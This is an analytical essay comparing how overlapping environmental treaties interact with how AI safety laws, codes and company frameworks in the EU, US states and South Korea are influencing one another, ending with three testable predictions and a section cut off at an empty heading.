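# What overlapping environmental agreements suggest about how AI safety frameworks will interact

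## Overlapping rules in the environment and in AI

Institutional interaction is the influence of one set of rules on the content or success of another. Political scientists and lawyers have studied it most closely in environmental policy, where governments have signed hundreds of treaties, usually addressing one problem at a time. No higher authority decides how these treaties fit together. Rules meant to limit severe harm from artificial intelligence have accumulated in a similar way since 2023. The European Union, several US states, some Asian countries, standards bodies and AI developers have each written their own.

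Tree planting is a much-discussed case of overlapping environmental rules. The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 agreement under the UN climate convention, committed industrialised countries to bring their greenhouse gas emissions at least 5 percent below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. Growing trees take carbon out of the air, so these countries could count newly planted forest towards their targets. Most of them also belonged to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, whose members must protect ecosystems and keep out foreign species that threaten them. Pontecorvo (1999), in *Interdependence between Global Environmental Regimes*, compared the two texts and found them in tension. The surest way to absorb a lot of carbon within the protocol's five-year accounting period was to plant a single fast-growing species, often one not native to the region. Such a plantation holds far fewer species than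 a natural forest, protects the soil less well and resists fire and disease poorly. No clause of the protocol expressly required countries to consider these effects before planting.

Pontecorvo also found a loophole in the official guidelines, which defined reforestation as planting on land that had "historically" been forested and set no minimum gap between felling and replanting. A country could clear an old forest, use the timber, replant in 2008 and claim credit for the new growth. Developing countries had no targets under the protocol, so they could clear land before a paid replanting project without anyone counting the emissions.

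Pontecorvo, writing before the protocol took effect, called these conflicts potential, and the protocol's members later fixed part of the problem. According to the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Interlinkages between Biological Diversity and Climate Change* (2003), reforestation came to mean planting on land that had no forest in 1990, which removed the reward for felling and replanting. The Marrakesh Accords of 2001 added a principle on conserving biodiversity and capped the use of forest credits, according to *LULUCF*, the UNFCCC secretariat's summary of the climate convention's decisions on land use. Planting on degraded land usually helps wildlife, but planting on natural grassland destroys a habitat, and the 1990 rule did not prevent that. By May 2010, only 14 of the 2,171 projects registered under the protocol's scheme for developing countries were planting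 projects. The harm through that scheme was therefore probably small, even though the text plainly created the incentive, so people should be cautious about inferring a conflict from the wording of two agreements alone.

Suppose that intruders copy the weights of a leading AI model, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run it. The developer earns more than $500 million a year, sells in Europe and has signed the EU's code for general-purpose AI. That code requires it to report the breach to the European AI Office within five days. California's law requires a report only if the theft has led to death or injury, and allows 15 days. California can also fine the developer up to $1 million for breaking its own published safety policy, which describes how it protects its weights.

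The European and Californian rules differ in other ways too. The European list of risks includes harmful manipulation, which California's omits, while California's includes AI systems that commit crimes such as extortion or theft on their own. California makes the developer publish its safety policy. In Europe the developer sends the policy to the AI Office and publishes a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. A developer can satisfy both authorities, with some extra paperwork, by meeting the stricter rule on each point. This is a milder problem than the Kyoto one, where a sensible response to one treaty could defeat the purpose of another.

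### Regimes, complexes and interactions

In the political scientist Stephen Krasner's classic definition, a regime consists of the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures "around which actors' expectations converge" in some area of international relations. *Institutional Interaction in Global Environmental Governance* (Oberthür and Gehring, 2006) uses the term more narrowly, for rules that governments have negotiated on one issue, with a separate process for making further decisions. The ozone treaties are a regime in this sense. The narrower meaning is more useful here because negotiators can deliberately change negotiated rules but not habits.

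Fragmentation is the division of rule-making on one subject among several bodies with no common authority above them. A regime complex is a group of overlapping regimes on one subject with no agreed hierarchy. Orsini (2023), in *Regime Complexes as a Model of Multilateral Governance*, explains that the two terms describe much the same arrangements but imply different things about them. Kal Raustiala and David Victor coined "regime complex" in 2004 for the rules on plant genetic resources, which the biodiversity, agriculture and intellectual-property regimes all governed. A 2013 refinement of the definition required at least three regimes, with overlapping membership and with interactions that people recognise as potentially problematic. The term implies that the regimes form a structure, so that a change in one can affect the others. Scholars who prefer "fragmentation" doubt that such a structure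 exists yet.

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) applied the term "regime complex" to AI because AI governance has many partly overlapping arrangements and no central institution. Geith (2026), in *The AI governance regime complex*, is a little more cautious, calling the arrangements "nascent" and saying that they resemble a regime complex. The comparison with environmental agreements is weakest on membership. In 1998 the biodiversity convention had 174 members and the climate convention 176, so nearly the same governments belonged to both and could, in principle, carry a concern from one to the other. California, by contrast, has no seat in the EU's institutions. The overlap in AI is mainly in the companies that the rules cover, which can lobby over the laws but have no vote on them.

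A developer's own safety policy is not a regime, because the developer did not negotiate it with anyone. "AI safety framework" is therefore a better general term for any law, code, commitment, company policy or standard meant to limit severe harm from AI.

An interaction occurs when one framework, the source, causally influences the rules or effectiveness of another, the target. Oberthür and Gehring insist that the influence runs one way, so two treaties that affect each other have two interactions, and the analyst has to find a separate cause for each. Frameworks that don't influence each other merely coexist.

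Only some of the opening cases clearly count as interactions under this test. Kyoto's tree-planting credits affected the biodiversity convention through the behaviour of those who planted the trees. The biodiversity convention may also have influenced the climate rules. Its members asked for cooperation with the climate convention in 1998, and a biodiversity principle appeared in the climate rules three years later, but that sequence does not prove that one led to the other. California's 15-day deadline and Europe's five-day deadline coexist, unless one of them starts to change how developers behave under the other. California's power to fine companies that break their own policies is already an interaction, with the law as the source and the company's policy as the target, because the law adds a penalty for breaking the policy.

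Synergy is interaction that helps the target reach its aim, and disruption is interaction that hinders it. The EU's Nitrates Directive, a law on pollution from farming, created synergy when it helped countries carry out their declarations on cleaning up the North Sea. Because interaction is judged by the target's own aim, a law that helps a company follow a weak safety policy more faithfully also counts as synergy.

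### Why environmental treaties multiplied

Until the 1970s, governments adopted about one environmental treaty a year. From the 1980s they adopted about five a year, and by the early 2000s the total had passed 200, according to figures Oberthür and Gehring take from an earlier count. Totals depend heavily on what counts as a treaty, and a broader count covering 1868 to 2011 comes to more than 700. By then the EU had produced more than 200 environmental laws of its own.

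The number of environmental agreements has grown partly because more and more environmental damage crosses borders. Steiner, Kimball and Scanlon (2003) connect the importance of these treaties to that change. The change explains why governments needed more agreements, but not why they kept them separate. Gehring and Oberthür (2008) observe in *Interplay* that states often pursue a common interest by founding a new institution when they could have enlarged an old one. Each institution then acquires its own regular conference of members, which can develop that institution's rules but has no power over the rules of other institutions.

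For example, every attempt to negotiate a general forest treaty had failed when Pontecorvo wrote in 1999. The climate convention treated forests as stores of carbon, the biodiversity convention treated them as habitat, and the desertification convention dealt with the soil they hold in place. A decision about a single forest could affect all three concerns, but no conference had forests as a whole on its agenda.

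The same governments sign agreements that work against each other, partly for domestic reasons. The Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity found that countries rarely took up the chance to serve climate and biodiversity together. It blamed poor coordination among national agencies as well as among the agreements.

Some overlap, though, was deliberate. The countries around the North Sea set up a series of high-level conferences to speed up pollution control in waters that an existing body, with almost the same members, already governed. Germany and a few other states pressed for the International Renewable Energy Agency, founded in 2009, because Germany thought the older International Energy Agency was neglecting renewables. The number of bodies is therefore a poor measure of disorder, since states created some of them to get around a body that had stalled. Anyone who proposes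 to remove the duplication, for instance by creating a world environment organisation, has to take that into account.

### The AI frameworks as of December 2026

AI rules have multiplied faster, at least on a loose count. Tallberg and colleagues cite a Council of Europe inventory in which international organisations launched 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021, and national authorities launched 154. Many of these were soft law, meaning principles, guidelines and recommendations that no court enforces. The far fewer frameworks below are the main ones that bear on severe harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. The laws identify these models mostly by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

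| Framework | Whom it covers | Legal force | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and offered in the EU, with some exceptions | Binding | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the AI Act | July 2025 |
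| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Binding; fines up to $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Binding | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Binding | In force from 1 January 2027; safety policies and audits from 1 January 2028 |
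| South Korea's AI Basic Act | For its safety duties, developers of systems at or above 10²⁶ operations | Binding; no fines for at least the first year | In force since 22 January 2026 |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | Companies that signed, 16 at first | Voluntary; no penalty | May 2024 |
| Company frameworks | The developer that wrote each one | Voluntary in origin; state laws make large developers keep to them | From 2023 |
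| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that adopts it | Voluntary; outside auditors can certify compliance | December 2023 |
| European harmonised standards | Companies that choose to follow them | Voluntary; compliance creates a legal presumption of meeting the AI Act | Commission request of 2023 |

The AI Act covers much more than frontier models. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices. The newest ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, applies from December 2026. The overview also describes high-risk uses, such as scoring exams or sorting job applications. The rules on severe harm are in a separate part of the Act, which covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The AI Office, which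 enforces these rules for the Commission, can exempt a model above the computing threshold or apply the rules to one below it.

The Code of Practice sets out detailed steps for meeting those duties. A signatory writes a safety and security framework, sends the AI Office a report on each such model before selling it in Europe, and should normally bring in independent evaluators. The duties apply whether or not a company signs. Meta declined to sign, so it has to satisfy the Commission by some other adequate means.

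California's SB 53 covers catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a safety framework, issue a report with each new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from AI they use internally. They must also report critical safety incidents, within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law gives special protection to employees who work on these risks if they report a danger.

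New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law, but requires a more detailed safety framework and gives developers 72 hours to report most incidents. Illinois sets the same 72-hour deadline and adds a yearly independent audit. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed the required documents, but does not have to judge whether the models are safe. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, so any account of how the three state laws affect each other in practice is still a forecast.

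South Korea's AI Basic Act is the main Asian counterpart. Developers of systems above its computing threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and keep a process for handling incidents. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations, the same as California's and ten times the European one, so a model can fall under the European rules but not the Korean or Californian ones.

Voluntary commitments came before most of the laws. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers promised to publish frameworks defining the level of risk they considered intolerable, and to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below that level. Some already had such policies, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023. A company can change its policy at any time, but the state laws require a large developer to follow whatever version it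 has published.

Other bodies write technical standards. ISO/IEC 42001, from the two main international standards organisations, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work in general and sets no limit on what a model may do. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards for the AI Act, mainly for its high-risk uses. Providers could also use a future European standard for general-purpose models to show compliance, as they can now use the Code.

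### What a prediction would have to state

Ten frameworks have 90 possible interactions, since each can affect the nine others. Most of these interactions probably won't occur, so a general prediction that AI frameworks will influence one another is likely to be correct but nearly useless. A prediction worth testing would specify which framework affects which, whether it helps or hinders the other, and how the influence is transmitted. For example, negotiators might copy a rule that worked elsewhere, a commitment under one framework might limit what its parties can accept in another, or a company might change its conduct to satisfy one authority and so alter the results that a second authority gets.

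One could predict, for instance, that New York's 72-hour deadline will speed up incident reports in California, because developers will find it easier to write one report for both states. California's emergency office could check this within a year or two by counting the reports that arrive within three days. The prediction would be wrong if developers kept taking the full 15 days that California allows.

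It is uncertain whether the environmental record can support predictions of this kind. None of the ten AI frameworks is a treaty between states, and Oberthür and Gehring, whose collection of 163 interactions is the largest body of evidence on the environmental side, expressly did not claim that their findings hold outside environmental governance. A finding about treaties carries over to AI only if the pathway behind it exists there too, which has to be shown separately for each pathway. A state legislature, a standards committee and a company's safety team do not learn from or bind one another in the way that two conferences of the same governments do.

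## What a study of 163 environmental interactions found

Most early research on overlapping institutions dealt with conflicts that had already become political issues, such as the one between free trade and environmental trade bans. Oberthür and Gehring wanted a wider sample, so between late 2000 and early 2003, with EU funding, they and colleagues at four institutes in Germany, Britain and Norway looked for interactions whether or not anyone was arguing about them. Specialists on each treaty or law wrote the case studies, and the two editors compared the results.

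### How the team found and divided its cases

The team started from eleven "core institutions" and looked for the most significant interactions between each of them and other international institutions or EU laws. Six were international: the climate regime, the biodiversity convention, the regime against pollution of the Northeast Atlantic, the global fisheries regime, the convention on trade in endangered species (CITES) and the World Trade Organization (WTO). The other five were EU directives on water, industrial pollution, habitats, air quality and the release of genetically modified organisms. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the original plan included a twelfth, on environmental liability, but the book has no chapter on it.

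The editors chose politically important institutions that covered different parts of the environment and that experts thought likely to interact with others in significant ways. Because of that last requirement, the study cannot show how often two institutions coexist without influencing each other. It can help estimate what interactions among the ten AI frameworks would tend to be like, but not how many of the 90 possible ones will happen.

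Institutions rarely affect each other along a single one-way path, so Gehring and Oberthür (2004), in *Exploring regime interaction*, explained how to break a complicated relationship into cases with one source, one target and one pathway. Their main example was the effect of the ozone treaties on the climate treaties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 helped the climate regime by phasing out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which warm the climate as well as destroying ozone. But it also harmed the climate regime by promoting substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons, that are powerful greenhouse gases. Climate negotiators also used the protocol's procedure for dealing with members that break the rules as a precedent when designing their own. Treating these as three separate cases shows their different effects and causes, which a single verdict on the two regimes would hide.

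When two agreements influence each other, the analyst separates the influence into cases by time. A fairly weak global agreement on trade in hazardous waste may have prompted African governments to ban waste imports through a regional treaty. Such regional bans may then have strengthened the governments that wanted a global ban on waste exports from rich countries to poorer ones, and the members of the global agreement eventually adopted that ban. The global agreement is the source of influence in the first case and the target in the second.

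This method makes it possible to look for a cause in each case, but the total of 163 depends on how the researchers divided the relationships into cases. Gehring and Oberthür wrote in 2004 that a case "is an analytical construction", and that a closer look at ozone and climate might turn up more cases. Dividing the relationships more finely might also change the proportions of helpful and harmful cases.

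The team also preferred short, obvious causal chains to long, doubtful ones. It deliberately left out interactions that had little effect on how well an institution performed, such as attempts to reduce paperwork by streamlining reports. Much of the complaint about overlapping AI laws concerns duplicate paperwork, which the study therefore doesn't cover.

The specialists then coded their own cases. The comparison covered whether the effect was good or bad for the target, whether both institutions belonged to the same policy field, and whether anyone had intended the effect. It also covered differences in aims, members and means, any political response, and whether there was room for further improvement. This list comes from Van Asselt (2007), *Rüdiger Wolfrum and Nele Matz, Conflicts in International Environmental Law*, a joint review of that book and this one.

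### Four ways one institution can affect another

Before the case studies began, the editors derived four possible pathways from existing theories of institutions and negotiation, and they believed the list was complete. In the later article *The causal mechanisms of interaction between international institutions*, Gehring and Oberthür also treat the four as mutually exclusive, so each case belongs to only one.

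In **cognitive interaction**, knowledge or ideas from the source institution change what decision-makers in the target think is worth doing, and they change their rules. The two institutions don't need to share members or subjects, and anyone can pass on the information, including a campaign group or a treaty's secretariat. Sometimes the target copies a model without being asked, as the climate negotiators did with the ozone procedure. Sometimes the source asks for help, as when CITES asked the World Customs Organization to adapt its customs codes. In both cases the target's members have to agree, and they have no reason to adopt something that would damage their own institution, so the effect on the target is usually good, or at worst neutral.

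**Interaction through commitment** works through promises. Governments accept an obligation in one institution, and the obligation changes which options are attractive to them in another. Some governments must belong to both, and the subjects must overlap. The result then depends on how the two institutions differ:

- If they have different aims, they tend to obstruct each other. WTO members have promised not to discriminate against imported goods, which makes it harder for them to agree on trade sanctions in an environmental treaty.
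- If they share an aim and one has fewer members, the smaller group can agree first and then press its rules on the larger one, where resistance has become weaker.
- If they share aims and members but have different powers, governments can take a promise from one to the other and gain an extra means of enforcing it. North Sea states did this when they turned political declarations into binding law.

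In **behavioural interaction**, the source leads companies, citizens or governments to act differently, and their actions make the target more or less effective. The target's own decision-making plays no part. Kyoto's incentive to plant fast-growing trees is the standard example. The 2006 study found no distinct types of behavioural interaction. Two years later, Gehring and Oberthür proposed that the outcome again depends on the aims of the two institutions. They expected changed behaviour to help a target that shares the source's aim and often to harm one that does not.

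**Impact-level interaction** takes place between the things that agreements govern. Gehring and Oberthür illustrate this with two fishing agreements, one protecting cod and the other herring. Because cod eat herring, the herring decline if the cod agreement succeeds, even though no one has changed how they fish for herring.

The team counted cases of the first three mechanisms but left out impact-level interaction, because tracing it would have required following long causal chains through natural science, with many other influences. This omission may have made the record look somewhat better than it was, because both examples in the 2008 chapter are harmful. The other example is trade that stimulates economic growth and transport and so raises greenhouse gas emissions. Two examples are too few, though, to show that impact-level effects are usually bad. The editors also suspected that they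 had missed some cognitive interaction, because people often learn from another institution without recording it, and those missing cases would mostly have been helpful.

Every case in the collection fits one of the three counted mechanisms, but this does not confirm the theory, because the team looked for cases of these three kinds. Gehring and Oberthür later wrote that such models "cannot be empirically right or wrong" and compared them to the models of game theory, which help researchers understand real cases. For AI, the interaction models are mainly useful as a checklist of conditions. Someone who claims that California's law will change the EU's rules through commitment, for instance, has to identify a participant in the EU's decisions whom Californian law binds.

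### The results

The editors summarised their results mostly as shares, and the counts below are approximate because they are calculated from those shares. The range for synergies is wide because the editors described them only as "a clear majority". The lower end is just over half of 163, and the upper end includes every case that was not disruptive.

| Kind of case | Share that Oberthür and Gehring report | Approximate number |
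|---|---|---|
| Behavioural interaction | About half of all cases | 80 |
| Interaction through commitment | About 40 percent of all cases | 65 |
| Cognitive interaction | "Comparatively rare" | 15 to 20, the remainder |
| Synergy | A clear majority of all cases | 82 to 122 |
| Disruption | About a quarter of all cases | 40 |
| Synergy that nobody intended | Roughly half of synergies | 40 to 60 |
| Synergy with no collective response | Roughly 80 percent of synergies | 65 to 100 |
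| Disruption with a collective response | A majority of disruptions | More than 20 |

The editors pointed out that the balance of synergy and disruption went against the conventional wisdom in much of the earlier literature, which had treated overlap as a problem to reduce. They suggested that people react more strongly to the risk of a loss than to the prospect of a gain, so conflicts attract politicians and researchers while helpful effects go unnoticed. They also warned that a reform designed to minimise interaction could destroy something useful. Van Asselt's review cites Andrew Farmer's chapter on EU water and pollution law, which found that regulating the same thing twice was sometimes worthwhile as a safety net.

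More than 80 percent of interactions within environmental policy were synergistic, but most interactions between an environmental institution and one from another field, such as trade, were disruptive. The editors did not find this surprising, because institutions in different fields often have different objectives and supporters.

If most of the cross-field cases were disruptive, and only about 40 cases in the whole collection were disruptive, there cannot have been many more than 80 cross-field cases. About half of the collection or more must therefore have been interactions within environmental policy, which usually went well. So the overall majority for synergy depends partly on which agreements the team started with. A team that began with trade, farming and energy agreements might have found mostly disruption. The contrast between same-field and cross-field cases depends less on the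 mix of cases, so it is the more useful finding to apply to AI.

More than a third of the unplanned interactions were disruptive, whereas deliberate disruption was particularly rare. It occurred mainly when environmental policymakers wanted to force a change in an institution from another field. The editors expected more deliberate disruption in competitive areas such as security. AI fits that description much better than nature conservation does, because governments and companies openly compete over it.

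Most of the disruptions led to some collective response, but roughly 80 percent of the synergies did not. The editors attribute this to the fact that a disruption leaves someone aggrieved who then campaigns for a change, while the beneficiaries of a synergy just enjoy it.

In their 2008 chapter, Gehring and Oberthür wrote that people had "consumed" positive effects without further action in about 30 percent of their cases, which seems not to match the 80 percent figure. The 80 percent refers to the synergies and the 30 percent to the whole collection, but this does not fully explain the gap. Thirty percent of 163 is about 49 cases. Even if synergies were only a bare majority, 80 percent of them would be about 66 cases, or 40 percent of the collection.

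The 49 cases in the 2008 figure are most likely only the synergies that people could have strengthened but did not. The passage is about neglected potential, and the coding recorded whether each interaction left room for improvement. If this reading is right, between half and three-quarters of the synergies without a response had unused potential. In the others, inaction may have been sensible because the benefit arrived without any help. The 30 percent figure would then be a better measure of waste than the 80 percent one.

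### Weaknesses in the evidence

The editors were confident that their results "at least roughly" reflected international and EU environmental governance, but they said the sample was not statistically representative. Experts chose the core institutions and the cases and judged the effects, so a shared tendency to see a treaty as successful could have influenced all of these steps. The team ignored political prominence, which reduced a well-known bias towards conflict, but the cases were still ones that experts had noticed rather than a random sample. The editors described their conclusions as hypotheses for others to test on other samples.

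The study also draws heavily on EU law. Five of the eleven core institutions were EU directives, and about two-thirds of the cases studied in detail involved the EU, because the team chose roughly equal numbers of interactions between international institutions, between EU laws, and between an EU law and an international institution. Unlike treaties, EU directives all come from one Commission and are subject to one court. Disruption was indeed somewhat more frequent at the international level, although synergy was still more common than disruption there.

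California and the EU, like two treaties, have no common authority above them. But California and New York are both subject to Congress and the federal courts, much as EU laws share a legislature. The study's EU cases may therefore be a better guide to how American state laws will interact than their European origin suggests.

The count's most serious weakness is that it gives every case the same weight, so a disruption that cripples a treaty counts as much as a synergy that slightly improves another. In a review, van Asselt objected that readers could not tell which interactions needed urgent attention, and asked how anyone could measure an institution's progress towards its ultimate target or show that an interaction had caused it. Even a recorded synergy may have done little in practice. John Lanchbery's chapter on endangered species found that institutions could support each other in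 their decisions without always improving matters on the ground. Zelli, who studies conflicts between regimes, looks to knowledge and power to explain whether and why one regime prevails, which a tally of cases cannot show. Helpful interactions outnumbered harmful ones in this collection, but that does not establish that overlap does more good than harm.

Splitting everything into pairs may also miss effects that appear only when many institutions interact. Oran Young, a political scientist who wrote the book's foreword, called the approach "reductionist" and noted that other researchers prefer to study whole groups of institutions for this reason. For example, four reporting laws might each improve a company's safety work slightly but together leave its safety staff with no time for anything else. Coding each case separately would record four synergies and miss the combined burden. The editors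 hoped that researchers could later recombine the individual cases, but they did little of this themselves.

When Gehring and Oberthür reviewed the field in 2008, they knew of no other study with a large number of cases, though a few scholars had begun to analyse parts of the subject statistically. Researchers have since treated environmental agreements as a network and compared how legally demanding the agreements are. Agreements with many direct or indirect links spread "soft" law to one another, meaning provisions with little binding force, but this did not hold for "hard" law. This finding supports the claim that institutions shape one another's rules, and adds a limit that the 2006 study did not report. It does not show how often the influence helps, so it neither confirms nor corrects the figure of one disruption in four.

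### Three predictions for AI

The environmental findings suggest three predictions about AI, each with a threshold at which it would count as wrong. A fair test would copy the stronger part of the 2006 study's design by listing the pairs of frameworks first and then searching for every interaction between them, not just those reported in the news. The end of 2028 is a reasonable date for the test because New York's and Illinois's laws will have been in force for two years by then.

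**Frameworks with the same aim will mostly help one another.** This prediction fails if half or fewer of the documented interactions between AI safety frameworks have helped the framework affected. A share above 80 percent would match the environmental record. California's power to fine developers for breaking their own safety policies supports the prediction if it makes developers follow those policies more closely. If developers also write vaguer policies to avoid fines, that is a separate interaction and counts against the prediction. Anyone testing this should report how serious each effect was as well as the count, to avoid repeating the main fault of the original study.

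**Frameworks from different policy fields will mostly clash.** This prediction covers interactions between an AI safety framework and a rule from a field such as trade, competition or national security. For example, a security rule might forbid a developer to give a foreign regulator the technical details that the regulator's safety law requires. The prediction fails if half or fewer of these interactions hinder the target. A clash need not end in court. By 2008, according to Gehring and Oberthür, more than 20 environmental treaties contained trade measures, yet no one had brought a dispute over carrying out such a treaty to the WTO. Testers must assign each rule to a policy field before they look at its effects, because otherwise they could put any two clashing rules in different fields and make the prediction true by definition. The AI Act will be hard to classify because it is both a safety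 law and an EU internal market law.

**Authorities will leave most of the available synergies unused.** A synergy is available when one framework already helps another and authorities could increase the benefit by acting together. For example, California and New York could share their incident reports, so that each state learned of failures that developers reported only to the other. The prediction is wrong if authorities act jointly on at least half of these opportunities within two years of a public proposal to do so. Velázquez Gomar, introducing an interview study of biodiversity treaties, likewise observed that potential synergies often go unused.

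This third prediction is the most likely of the three to fail. Environmental synergies went unused because nobody was aggrieved enough to demand more, whereas AI developers pay for every duplicated duty and can afford to lobby for coordination. But they have most to gain from coordination that makes compliance cheaper. Pooled incident reports would mainly benefit the public and might not have such well-funded advocates.

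## How one framework becomes the model for another

The Kyoto negotiators borrowed the ozone treaties' procedure for dealing with rule-breakers without being asked to. Gehring and Oberthür explain that this kind of borrowing can happen between any two institutions, whatever their members and subjects, because all treaties need ways to monitor their members, make decisions and respond to breaches. Someone who knows of a solution brings it into talks elsewhere, and the negotiators there often change it to suit their needs before adopting it.

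Institutions need more in common when one asks another for help. When CITES asked the World Customs Organization to adapt its customs codes, the two bodies' subjects had to overlap, though they did not need the same members. Customs officers apply CITES trade restrictions at the border, and without that link new codes would have been useless to CITES. The change mainly benefited CITES by making its restrictions easier to enforce.

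The conditions for one framework to become a model for another are strictest when a small group moves first, as with the regional waste bans that later shaped the Basel Convention, the global treaty on trade in hazardous waste. Governments that had accepted a ban had a reason to want it everywhere. They could press for it in the global talks because they also belonged to the convention and it covered the same subject.

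AI frameworks seldom share members in this way, so unprompted borrowing is the easiest route. Learning of any kind was the rarest mechanism in the environmental collection, but it will probably account for a larger share of interactions between AI frameworks. Requests for help are also possible. In 2023, for example, the European Commission asked standards bodies to write standards for the AI Act.

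### From company policies to three state laws

Developers wrote the first of the current AI frameworks themselves in 2023. That autumn, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a computing threshold for frontier models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that most state bills still use that threshold, although the Trump administration has turned away from the order's approach. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks like those some of them already had. CSIS thinks the Seoul text probably came out of negotiations with AI firms in the weeks before the summit, which would mean that the companies supplied the model for the commitments they signed.

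California's legislators then made the practice compulsory in *California SB 53* (2025). They found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. This is documented borrowing, because the legislators named the practice they were copying and explained why they made it a duty.

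SB 53 also had a more academic source. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. He then commissioned the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models to advise on a replacement. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended transparency, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out these recommendations and said it was much narrower than SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 and, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, presented it as a blueprint for other states.

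New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul would not sign it as written. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations with a complete rewrite that followed SB 53 almost word for word. She signed the act on 19 December, after legislators agreed to amend it in 2026. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan write in *The new frontier* that the amendment was introduced that January and signed in March. They call it a remarkably rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", the spread of California's rules to other states.

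Gluck compared the two laws clause by clause in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* and found the same definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident, the same computing and revenue thresholds, and a nearly identical list of what a safety framework must contain. New York Governor Kathy Hochul said that the RAISE Act "builds on California's recently adopted framework", as quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

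Illinois followed when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) describes it as modelled on the California and New York laws. The wording of a late draft, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, suggests that the drafters started from California's text and inserted New York's reporting clause. Developers must describe how they "approach" each risk, which is California's verb, where New York has "handle". The draft also encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their disclosures, a provision of California's SB 53 that New York left out. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents comes from New York, as does the rule that the clock starts once a developer has grounds for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred.

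### Similar rules without a proven source

Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit, which neither California nor New York had made compulsory. The closest match is the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which never became law. It would have required a developer to "annually retain a third-party auditor to perform an independent audit of compliance". The Illinois draft has almost the same phrase, with "third party" in place of "third-party auditor". Somebody probably copied it, but we cannot tell from the wording alone who did or from which document, since early versions of the RAISE Act also required outside evaluation. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had pushed for such a requirement in the earlier laws and lost. They may have carried the clause from one state to the next. If so, a defeated bill became a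 model, and a researcher who studied only laws in force would miss its influence.

The link between the EU's Code of Practice and the state laws is harder to establish. The Code appeared in July 2025, while California's legislators were still amending SB 53, and its safety chapter requires many of the same things as the bill. CSIS accepts that EU policy may have had some influence but doubts that Europe exported its model. It attributes the similarity to "coevolution", in which largely the same people worked on several texts at once. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford vice-chaired another working group and co-wrote the California report. The same few companies also commented on every draft.

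When the same people help write two frameworks, the rules can be similar even if neither framework influenced the other, so the resemblance alone does not meet Oberthür and Gehring's test for an interaction. Sharing authors also makes influence easy, because someone who has just argued over a clause in one process can bring it to the next the same week. To find out whether one framework influenced the other, a researcher would have to trace particular clauses through dated drafts, as one can with the state laws.

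The order in which states pass laws can also mislead about which state copied which. In September 2026, two months after Illinois adopted its audit, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), one creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. CSIS reports that Virginia and Connecticut had already enacted a scheme of independent verification organisations by June, and California's first law resembles that scheme more than the Illinois audit.

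### Three states and Congress

The three state laws are also the nearest AI counterpart to the regional waste bans. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Carson, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the states have in effect set a national compliance standard, since developers offer the same models everywhere. According to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed this development, which it calls "reverse federalism".

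A federal bill may follow the state laws. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act, and CSIS found that its section on frontier models contains the same main duties as those laws.

The mechanism differs from the Basel one. An African government that had banned waste imports was itself a party to the global negotiation and had its own commitment to defend, whereas a member of Congress from California is not bound by SB 53. The pressure on Congress comes mainly from companies that already have to comply with state law and want a single national version of it. The draft would also bar states from regulating AI development for three years. State rules could therefore shape the federal law and then lose force under it, while governments with a regional waste ban could keep it after the global rules changed.

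### What nine frameworks have in common

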